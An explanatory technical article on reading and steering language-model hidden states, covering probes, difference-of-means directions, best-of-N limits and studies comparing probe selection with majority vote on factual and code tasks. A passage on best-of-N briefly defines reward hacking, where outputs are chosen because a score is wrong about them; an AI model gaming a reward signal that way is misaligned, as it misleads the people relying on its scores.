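# Steering or selecting language model outputs using internal representations

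## How hidden states can be read and changed

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt one piece of text at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Before each pick, the model computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called hidden states or activations, which users normally don't see. Some of these numbers vary with properties of the text, such as its tone or whether an answer is correct.

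Developers can use this in two ways. In selection, they have the model write several answers, compute a score from the hidden states behind each one, and return the answer with the highest score. In steering, they change the hidden states while the model is writing to change the answer. Unlike fine-tuning, both methods leave the model's trained parameters unchanged.

### From tokens to hidden states

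Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. It then uses a table learned in training to turn that number into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the word "cat" becomes token 1777 and then a vector that starts with 0.41.

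The vector next passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can take up something from the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The other part, a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a result and adds it to what was already there:

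new vector = old vector + attention result + network result

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls this running total the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the value of the stream at that point. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers, so each token has about 100,000 hidden-state numbers in total.

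The additive structure makes steering possible. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A vector that a researcher adds enters the same sum, and later layers process it together with the model's own contributions.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one number for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to generate text, distinguishes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, from sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Greedy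 decoding gives the same output each time for a given prompt, while a second run with sampling may well start differently. Since every token becomes part of the input for the next one, an early "No" in place of "Yes" can change the whole answer.

A setting called temperature controls how much the samples differ. The model divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 raises the first token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87. Lower temperatures make the samples more similar, which gives a selector less variety to choose from.

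### Probes and directions

A linear probe is a small classifier that turns a hidden state into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1. To train a probe for correctness, researchers collect graded answers, record the hidden state behind each, and fit w and b so that p is high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones.

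Researchers also have to choose which tokens' hidden states to use. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden state at the last token before the answer begins. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) averages the hidden states over all input tokens. A probe that reads only the input cannot distinguish between several answers to it, so selecting among sampled answers requires a position after they begin to differ. Even a probe that fits well may be measuring something other than correctness, such as length if the correct answers in the training set happen to be shorter.

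A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the mean hidden state of examples that lack the property from the mean of those that have it. This gives the difference-of-means direction, v = μ₊ − μ₋. The examples often come in pairs that differ only in the property. For example, Braun pairs two copies of a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, one followed by the letter of the impatient answer and the other by the letter of the patient one. Subtracting within each pair removes most of what the two texts share, and averaging over many such questions reduces the influence of details specific to any one question.

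Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers. In a set of graded answers, the correct ones average (2, 1, 0) and the incorrect ones average (0, 1, −1), so the difference is v = (2, 0, 1). For a probe, set w = v and b = −1.5, which puts p = 0.5 halfway between the two averages. A new answer with h = (1, 3, −1) gets 2 + 0 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so p = 0.38. Two more samples for the same prompt, with hidden states (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), get p = 0.92 and p = 0.18. Selection returns the answer with p = 0.92 without changing any hidden state.

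Steering puts the same v to a different use:

h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. With α = 0.5, the first hidden state becomes (1, 3, −1) + (1, 0, 0.5) = (2, 3, −0.5), and the probe's output rises from 0.38 to 0.88. Adding αv increases v·h by α times the squared length of v, here 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, whatever the later layers do with the result. A higher probe score after steering is therefore not evidence of a better answer, because being able to read a property does not guarantee being able to control it. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes a typical set-up, which adds αv at one chosen layer and at every token the model generates. All later layers and tokens build on the altered values.

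The example used one vector for both reading and changing hidden states, but the best probe and the difference of means can point in different directions. For instance, a hidden state might consist of two numbers. In correct answers, the first is 1 + n and the second is n, where n is noise that varies from answer to answer. In incorrect answers, both numbers equal n. The averages differ only in the first number, so the difference of means is v = (1, 0). The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, which gives w = (1, −1). Steering along w would lower the second number, even though its average is the same for correct and incorrect answers.

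Im and Li prove that the difference of means is the best fixed vector to add to hidden states that lack a property, if the aim is to minimise their average squared distance to their partners that have it. The proof uses only the fact that the mean of a set of points minimises the average squared distance to them. The result concerns distances between hidden states and does not show how adding the vector affects the text the model writes. The difference within a single pair may also be far from the average, in which case the shared vector is a poor fit for that pair.

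### Choosing among samples

Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs for one prompt, scores each and returns the highest-scoring one. The score usually comes from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. A probe can replace the reward model by computing the score from hidden states.

Majority vote and oracle accuracy also help to judge a selector. Majority vote returns the most common answer among the samples. It needs no hidden states, but it only works when samples can give the same answer, such as a number or name, so it can't choose between eight different essays. Oracle accuracy is the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct, which is the highest accuracy any selector can reach.

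A model might generate eight samples for a calculation whose result is 42, with four ending in 36, two in 42, one in 40 and one in 48. Majority vote returns 36, the wrong answer. Under oracle selection, the question counts as solved because at least one sample ends in 42. A random pick is right one time in four, and a probe succeeds if it scores either of the two samples that end in 42 highest.

If each sample is right with probability 0.2, eight independent samples are all wrong with probability 0.8^8, or about 0.17. The ceiling is the probability that at least one is right, about 0.83. This calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. If the model instead has a 0.4 probability of being right on half of the questions and is always wrong on the other half, its accuracy on a single sample is still 0.2, but the ceiling is much lower.

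| Samples per question | Oracle accuracy, all questions at 0.2 | Oracle accuracy, half at 0.4 and half at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Single-sample accuracy alone thus says little about how much selection could gain, and a study has to measure the ceiling on its own questions.

### How far each method can move the output

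Selection can only return an output that the model has already written, which limits how much it can change the model's behaviour. If an output has probability q on one draw, the chance that it appears at least once in N draws is at most N × q, so selection can make it at most N times as likely. With N = 8, an answer that the model gives once in a thousand samples will be returned at most eight times in a thousand, even if the score is badly wrong or someone has tampered with it. The same limit applies to groups of outputs, such as all answers that contain a certain kind of dangerous advice.

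Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derive the exact probability behind this limit in *BOND*. They multiply an output's original probability by two factors. The first is the share of the model's outputs that score no higher, raised to the power N − 1. This factor is at most 1 and shrinks quickly as N grows for low-scoring outputs. The second corrects for drawing the same output more than once and lies between 1 and N. Only a rare output that ranks near the top comes close to the full N-fold increase in probability.

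The probability of a common output can grow only by a much smaller factor. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) considers a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the bad one only if all N samples are bad, which happens 0.4% of the time with eight samples. The good output's probability therefore rises from 50% to 99.6%, not quite double. The paper also bounds the overall shift, which is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Earlier papers had treated ln N − (N − 1)/N as the exact value of this divergence, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper limit. For eight samples the limit is 1.20, whereas the divergence in the two-output model can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69.

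A larger N raises the limit on how much selection can improve outputs, but it also increases the possible effect of errors in the score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the N-fold limit to bound this effect. If the score and the true quality disagree on 1% of pairs of ordinary outputs, they can disagree on up to 8% of pairs in which one output was selected by best-of-8. At N = 100 the bound reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Selecting outputs that score well because the score is wrong about them is called reward hacking.

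Plain vector addition, h' = h + αv, has no such limit, because it can produce text that the model would not otherwise have written. Suppose that a steering vector raises the logit of one token by 10 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The odds of that token rise by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, so a probability of 0.0001 becomes 0.69. Small changes also accumulate over a long text. If steering makes each of a hundred particular tokens 1.1 times as likely, the whole sequence becomes almost 14,000 times as likely.

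This freedom is the main attraction of steering, since it could in principle produce a correct answer that would not appear in a thousand samples. It could equally produce text that the unmodified model would almost never generate. Braun discusses two explanations for why strong steering may go wrong. One is that a large α pushes the hidden state outside the range seen in training, which the later layers were not trained to handle, so the text may become incoherent. The other is that directions overlap. If a second property lies along (1, 0, 0) in the three-number example, then adding 0.5v = (1, 0, 0.5) also shifts that property by 1, which may be unintended.

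### Cost and access

Producing N outputs takes about N times as much computation as producing one. For an answer of 500 tokens, best-of-8 means generating 4,000 tokens and discarding 3,500 of them. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Steering generates the 500 tokens only once. For a model the size of Qwen 2.5 7B, it adds a vector of 3,584 numbers to the hidden state at each token, which is negligible next to the billions of operations the model already performs for that token. Scoring a sample with a linear probe takes similarly little computation, so almost all the extra computation in selection comes from generating the additional samples.

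Before either method can be used, someone has to collect labelled examples and choose a layer. Steering also requires test runs at several values of α to choose a strength.

Steering and selection are most often ruled out by a lack of access to hidden states. Xi and colleagues note that many customers use commercial models through text-only programming interfaces, which do not provide hidden states. Both methods are therefore limited to the companies that run the models and people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Selection only needs to read the hidden states and can do so after the text is finished, while steering requires software that can change them during the computation. Majority vote needs only the text.

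### Measuring success

The usual measure for a score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a correct answer, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, only one of the four possible pairs (0.6 and 0.7) is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means the score tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) notes that the AUROC needs no cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect" and does not depend on how many examples of each kind there are.

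For selection, an AUROC over all answers can be badly misleading, because most of its pairs combine answers to different questions. Consider five samples for an easy question and five for a hard one:

| | Scores of correct answers | Scores of incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.94, 0.92, 0.82, 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Hard question | 0.20 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 |

The ten answers form 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the score ranks 20 of them correctly, an AUROC of 0.80. But a selector only chooses among answers to the same question. Within each question, the score ranks two of the four pairs correctly, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The score separates the easy question from the hard one but doesn't help identify the correct answers to either. Xi and colleagues compute the within-question figure only on questions with both correct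 and incorrect samples, since the others have no pairs to rank. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes comparing one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question as the cleanest test.

With two samples per question, accuracy can be calculated from the within-question AUROC. If each sample is independently right with probability 0.2, both are right 4% of the time and exactly one is right 32% of the time. The choice matters only in that 32%. A selector with a within-question AUROC of 0.7 therefore has an accuracy of 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.7 = 0.264, compared with 0.20 for a random pick and 0.36 for the oracle. This is 40% of the available gain.

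Steering needs different measures because it can make correct outputs wrong. The correction rate is the share of originally wrong outputs that steering corrects, and the disruption rate is the share of originally right outputs that it makes wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 cases right, and steering corrects 10 of the 40 errors but makes 9 of the 60 right answers wrong. The correction rate is 25% and the disruption rate is 15%, but accuracy rises only from 60% to 61%.

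The effect of steering on accuracy also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, correcting 25% of its errors gains 2.5 cases on average, while disrupting 15% of its correct answers loses 13.5, so its accuracy falls to 79%. The more accurate the model already is, the lower the disruption rate has to be for steering to help. Almost any disturbance of the hidden states will correct some outputs and disrupt others, so Basu and colleagues also steer along a random direction, as a baseline that a meaningful direction should beat.

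## Choosing among sampled answers to factual questions

Questions such as "Who wrote this novel?" are a convenient test of selection because the answers are short, researchers can grade them against a database, and majority vote provides a baseline. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that a probe chose better answers than either majority vote or the model's own probabilities. In September 2026, Xi and colleagues found that a probe did only about as well as majority vote, even though it predicted very well how likely the model was to be right. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the probes were trained on different kinds of examples and the gains in *Inside-Out* were small.

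### From detecting errors to choosing answers

Selection with probes grew out of attempts to detect false statements. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's hidden states. They trained it on five topics, such as cities and animals, and tested it on a sixth. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and got almost the same results. The classifier was right about 83% of the time when it used a middle layer of Llama 2 7B.

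Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false sentences by replacing part of a true sentence at random, which produced claims such as hydrogen having an atomic number of 34. A language model would rarely write that, so a classifier could do well just by detecting improbable text. Servedio and colleagues built harder tests. One used false statements to which the model assigned a high probability, and another used the model's own answers to questions. Azaria and Mitchell's findings held up only in part, and the classifiers had trouble with the model-written answers.

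Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had already studied free-form answers. They found that probes work best when they read the hidden state at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", rather than at the end of the sentence. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, moving the probe from the last generated token to the answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. Using the average logit of the generated tokens instead of a probe gave an AUROC of only 0.60. The probes did not transfer between tasks that need different skills, such as recalling facts and judging the sentiment of a review.

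These are overall AUROCs, so we can infer little about selection from them. Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to pick from 30 sampled answers, and concluded that a model may encode the correct answer while repeatedly giving a wrong one. *Inside-Out* aimed to test that idea more strictly.

### Measuring knowledge by ranking answers

Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact as its ability to rank answers, given some method of scoring them:

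K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

If no scores are tied, K for a single question is the AUROC over its distinct answers. The full definition also averages over phrasings of the question, but the experiment used only one phrasing per question.

The paper compares what it calls external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, with an internal score from a linear probe. The simplest external score is the probability of generating the answer. Another, P(True), is the probability that the model says a proposed answer is correct when it is shown the question and answer and asked. The probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed the question and answer.

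One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
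| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probe scores the correct answer higher in every pair, although all six scores are below 0.5. A classifier with a cut-off at 0.5 would therefore reject every answer, while a selector that picks the highest score would return "Volvo Buses".

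The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and had a larger model grade them. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the correct answer from the database, so the researchers added it by hand.

The probe had a higher average K than every external score in all twelve combinations of model and question type. Its average lead over the best external score was 40% in relative terms, as it would be if the probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly and the best external score ranked 50%. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

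Adding missing answers disadvantages the generation probability, since an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples almost certainly has a very low probability. P(True), which does not have this disadvantage, was the best external score in every combination, and the probe still beat it.

### How much accuracy the probe gained

Better ranking led to only a modest gain in accuracy. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly:

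| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sampled answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, with the correct answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Oracle | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe scores 2.5 percentage points higher than greedy decoding, a 12% relative gain, but requires about a thousand times as much generation. It scores 1.7 points higher than majority vote. The comparison leaves out P(True), so it doesn't show how much the probe would gain over the best score that doesn't use hidden states.

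Gemma had the largest lead in K but the smallest gain in accuracy. K averages over pairs, while a selector succeeds only if a correct answer beats every wrong one. If a correct answer has an independent 95% chance of beating each of 20 wrong answers, it ranks first only 36% of the time. In the graded samples, wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the missing correct answers to the samples, the probe's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%. This 8.3-point increase is the further 40% relative gain (measured against greedy decoding) that the paper describes as out of reach. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong one, though the model had never produced a correct answer. For example, Gemma's samples included "Volvo" but never the correct answer, "Volvo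 Buses".

Drawing more samples is an inefficient way to find such answers. An answer that the model gives once in 10,000 draws has about a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 samples, and reaching a 50% chance takes roughly 7,000 samples.

The probe lost even more accuracy by ranking the available answers badly. The oracle, choosing from the same samples, was 20.6 points more accurate. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct samples were lucky guesses. A model that guesses names a thousand times will sometimes produce the right one without encoding anything that marks it as correct, and even a perfect reading of the hidden states would not identify that answer.

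### A calibrated score can be a poor selector

Xi and colleagues studied Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B, two reasoning models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a probe on TriviaQA and tested it on four sets of factual questions. Its scores were well calibrated, meaning answers with a score of about 0.8 were correct about 80% of the time. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the average gap between score and accuracy was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 17.8 for the confidence the model stated in words. The probe's overall AUROC was 0.948.

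It did much worse when comparing answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, pooled over the four sets. Counting how often each answer appeared gave 0.637 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral.

An invented example shows how a score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for selection. A model answers three questions ten times each, and the probe gives every answer to a question the same score:

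| Question | Correct samples | Score of each correct answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Partly known | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Barely known | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The scores match the accuracy exactly. Counting ties as half, the overall AUROC is 0.86, because most correct answers belong to the well-known question and most wrong ones to the barely known question. But the within-question AUROC is 0.5, and a selector can only pick at random, so its expected accuracy is 50%. If the wrong answers are all different, majority vote gets the first two questions right.

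The real probe was better than this, but not by enough to beat voting. With 32 samples per question, the percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| Question set | Qwen: majority vote | Qwen: probe | Qwen: oracle | Ministral: majority vote | Ministral: probe | Ministral: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.1 | 77.8 | 87.9 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 84.4 |
| EntityQuestions | 30.6 | 31.5 | 44.7 | 23.7 | 23.1 | 36.3 |
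| NQ-open | 49.2 | 45.8 | 69.5 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 63.1 |
| SimpleQA | 7.7 | 7.4 | 24.6 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 26.2 |

Averaged over the eight combinations, majority vote was right 38.7% of the time, the probe 38.1% and the oracle 54.6%. A small neural network probe did not predict correctness consistently better than the linear one.

Voting and probing can also fail on the same questions. In a multiple-choice experiment, Xi and colleagues asked Qwen each question several times, with the options in a different order each time. When the model chose the same wrong option every time, a vote would not catch the error, and the probe still gave the answer an average score of 0.67, too high to flag it.

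Xi and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe to measure confidence. A system could use it to decide when to withhold an answer or look up the facts, since both decisions depend on whether the model is likely to be right at all.

### Why the studies reached different results

The questions in *Inside-Out* came from EntityQuestions, which Xi and colleagues also used. On those questions, their probe beat majority vote by 0.9 points for Qwen and lost by 0.6 points for Ministral. In *Inside-Out*, the probe's lead over majority vote ranged from 1.1 points for Gemma to 2.3 for Mistral, so the two studies differ by a point or two of accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues also had the advantage of training their probe on the same four types of question they tested, while Xi and colleagues trained theirs only on TriviaQA.

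Training examples probably matter more. Xi and colleagues trained their Qwen probe on about 10,000 answers, roughly one per question. A probe can do well on such data by learning to recognise questions the model can answer, because most answers to those questions are correct. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues used questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. Every question then contributed one correct and one wrong answer, so recognising the question could not help the probe. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether ordinary training data would have given a worse selector.

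Nikolay Yudin compared training objectives directly, in a preprint on what the author calls trajectory probes. These are linear probes that summarise the hidden states over a whole answer. For each of eight layers, Yudin took the mean, the standard deviation and the last token's values, and compressed each to 256 numbers, giving 6,144 in total. The probe then learned from pairs of answers to the same question, with this loss:

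loss = ln(1 + e^(−(s₊ − s₋)))

Here s₊ is the score of the correct answer and s₋ is the score of the wrong one. The loss is 0.13 if the correct answer scores 2 higher than the wrong one and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower.

To see why the pairing helps, suppose that a hidden state is the sum of a part q that depends on the question and a part a that depends on the answer. A linear probe's score is then w·q + w·a. When the loss subtracts the two scores, w·q cancels:

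s₊ − s₋ = w·a₊ − w·a₋

The probe can reduce its loss only by learning what distinguishes the answers. A classifier that sees one answer per question can also reduce its loss through w·q, which raises its overall AUROC but doesn't help it choose among answers to the same question. Real hidden states may not split this cleanly, but Yudin's results fit the argument, since a classifier could select worse answers than a pairwise probe despite having a higher AUROC.

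Given four samples per question from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Yudin's probe chose a correct answer for 56.4% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 51.3% for majority vote. Each figure had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three runs, nearly as large as the difference. But the probe closed 58.4% of the gap between majority vote and the oracle, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which suggests that the two accuracies rose and fell together and the probe's lead was fairly stable. Gains in mathematics were smaller.

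| | *Inside-Out* | Xi and colleagues | Yudin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Three non-reasoning models | Two reasoning models | One non-reasoning model |
| Samples per question | 1,000 | 32 | 4 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Probe training | One correct and one wrong answer per question | About one answer per question | Pairs of answers to the same question |
| Probe's lead over majority vote, in points | 1.7 | −0.6 | 5.1 |

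The number of samples affects how strong a baseline majority vote is. With four samples, two correct answers and two identical wrong ones produce a tie, which a majority vote has to break arbitrarily. A probe can instead break it by estimating which answer is more likely to be correct. More samples make ties rarer, but the number of samples can't be the whole explanation, because Xi and colleagues found that the probe and majority vote stayed close at every sample count they tried on TriviaQA. They also normalised the wording of answers before counting votes, since variants of the same answer can otherwise split the vote and make the baseline look weaker.

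In *Inside-Out*, each distinct answer had a single score, but a reasoning model reaches the same answer through different chains of thought, and the probe may score each of them differently. Picking the highest of 32 scores then favours answers that got one unusually high score by chance.

Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to state a probe's score as its confidence, then drew 16 samples for each TriviaQA question. Returning the single most confident answer gave 77.8% accuracy, and majority vote gave 78.6%. Adding up the confidence of all samples with the same answer and returning the answer with the highest total gave 79.1%. This weighted vote was clearly better than picking the most confident sample, but its lead over majority vote was within the margin of error.

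The three studies differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Training on answers to the same question has the best support, because Yudin varied the objective within one study and there is a clear reason it should help.

### A shifted decision threshold

A probe can also look impressive because the model's outputs are a poor measure of the information they contain. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

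Most of this information was also present in the output probabilities. The researchers looked at the margin between the logits of the two possible answers:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

A model choosing between the two words outputs "YES" whenever the margin m is above 0. This model's m was above 0 in all 1,200 cases, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.887). For example, margins of 5 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one would be in the right order, but both would produce "YES". Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on some logical structures and tested it on others. Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect, mainly because it moved the margins back towards zero.

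Probes added even less in larger models. At 8 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.980 for the margin. Villuri and colleagues conclude that much of what other papers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities but is missed because the threshold is badly placed.

This is a strong objection to studies that compare a probe with the model's yes-or-no answers, but it does not explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*. That gap concerns how answers are ranked, so a single correction could close it only by changing their order. Moving a threshold or adding a constant to every score changes which answers count as correct but not their order. Gekhman and colleagues had also already compared their probe with the kind of baseline that Villuri and colleagues call for, because P(True) is the margin between two output tokens, converted to a probability.

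The wording of the P(True) prompt may still have mattered. Gekhman and colleagues had the models reply with "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. Villuri and colleagues found that using arbitrary letters as answers can badly impair a model's judgments. In one configuration, with "B" for valid and "A" for invalid, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03, so it almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones. P(True) did not fail like that in *Inside-Out*, where it was the best external score, but it might have done better with words instead of letters.

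The logic task is also quite different from recalling a fact. It is synthetic, each question covers one conclusion, and the premises contain everything needed to answer it. A model asked about an obscure record label instead has to retrieve the name from its parameters.

### Surface features

A probe may succeed partly because of an answer's length or format. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested this on a logic task with four sampled answers per question. On the 39 test questions with both correct and incorrect samples, a probe picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line picked a correct answer 35 times.

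Villuri and colleagues got a similar result when they had models write logical conclusions themselves. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, while a probe on the hidden states reached 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise without a probe. Grading by keyword overlap made the probes look better than they were, because those grades also depend partly on surface features of the text.

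Short factual answers leave less room for these shortcuts. Xi and colleagues trained a classifier for Qwen on TriviaQA using the length of the chain of thought, the stated confidence, the number of hesitations and the token probabilities. Its overall AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.948 for the probe. The probe therefore used more than these features to predict correctness, although this comparison again covers answers to different questions.

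The choice of training examples in *Inside-Out* could have introduced a subtler cue. The correct examples matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odd text. A probe might therefore have learned to give higher scores to names written as they appear in the database. That would also have raised the scores of the correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues added by hand, and so increased their estimate of how much accuracy was out of reach. Adding wrong names from the same database would show whether the probe's scores depend on correctness or just on the database's format.

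## Choosing among candidate programs without running them

Majority vote rarely works on the text of programs, because two correct solutions to the same task can look completely different. Developers usually choose by running every candidate on a set of tests, but they don't always have tests or a safe place to run the code. A score computed from hidden states requires neither. A 2025 study reported large gains from such a score, but they mostly disappear when the system has to return a single program. Later work found that the score depends heavily on the examples used to build it. A similar method has worked better for tool calls, where a probe can judge each parameter separately.

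### Building a correctness direction

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that other researchers had used to find directions for truthfulness. One of its example tasks is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 5 + 7 = 12. A wrong program starts its loop at position 1 instead of 0, so it checks 8 and 1 and returns 1. The direction from CodeLlama 7B's hidden states favours a correct program over this one, although the model assigns the wrong program a higher probability and doesn't state more confidence in the correct one.

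The method has five steps:

1. Collect programming tasks, each with a correct program and one that fails the tests.
2. Give the model the task and one of the programs, and record the hidden state at the last token in every layer. Do the same for the other program.
3. Subtract one hidden state from the other within each pair, then centre the differences by subtracting their mean.
4. Find the first principal component, which is the direction along which the centred differences vary most. Its sign is arbitrary, so choose the one that tends to give correct programs higher scores.
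5. Keep the layer whose direction best separates correct from incorrect programs on separate validation tasks.

To score a new program, the researchers put it in a prompt, ask how correct the code is, and take the dot product of the last hidden state and the direction. The resulting scores can rank several programs for the same task, but a single score has no meaning on its own.

The experiments covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of Python tasks. HumanEval has 164 short problems, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 more practical tasks that use external libraries. In the first experiment, the score was used to pick the benchmark's reference solution from a set that also contained three failed attempts by other models. Directions fitted on the same benchmark identified the reference solution in 50–56% of BigCodeBench tasks and 41–61% of HumanEval tasks. Guessing would succeed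 about 25% of the time, and no method based on the models' output probabilities or stated confidence got above about 41%.

### What the reported gains measure

In the second experiment, which was closer to practical use, each model wrote ten programs per task at temperature 1, and the researchers used the direction to rank them. The baseline was pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves with a single program, here sampled at temperature 0.2. On HumanEval, the best version of the method improved on pass@1 by 21.3% on average, compared with 17.7% for RankEF, a separate ranking model trained on the results of running programs. On BigCodeBench, the improvement was 51.1%, compared with 32.5% for random selection.

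These are relative gains, so a 51.1% improvement on a pass@1 of 10% would give about 15%. Even random selection improves on pass@1, because pass@1 allows only one attempt. The ranking measure, pass@rank-k, counts a task as solved if any of the top k programs is correct, with k from 1 to 5. If one of the ten programs is correct, five random picks will include it half the time.

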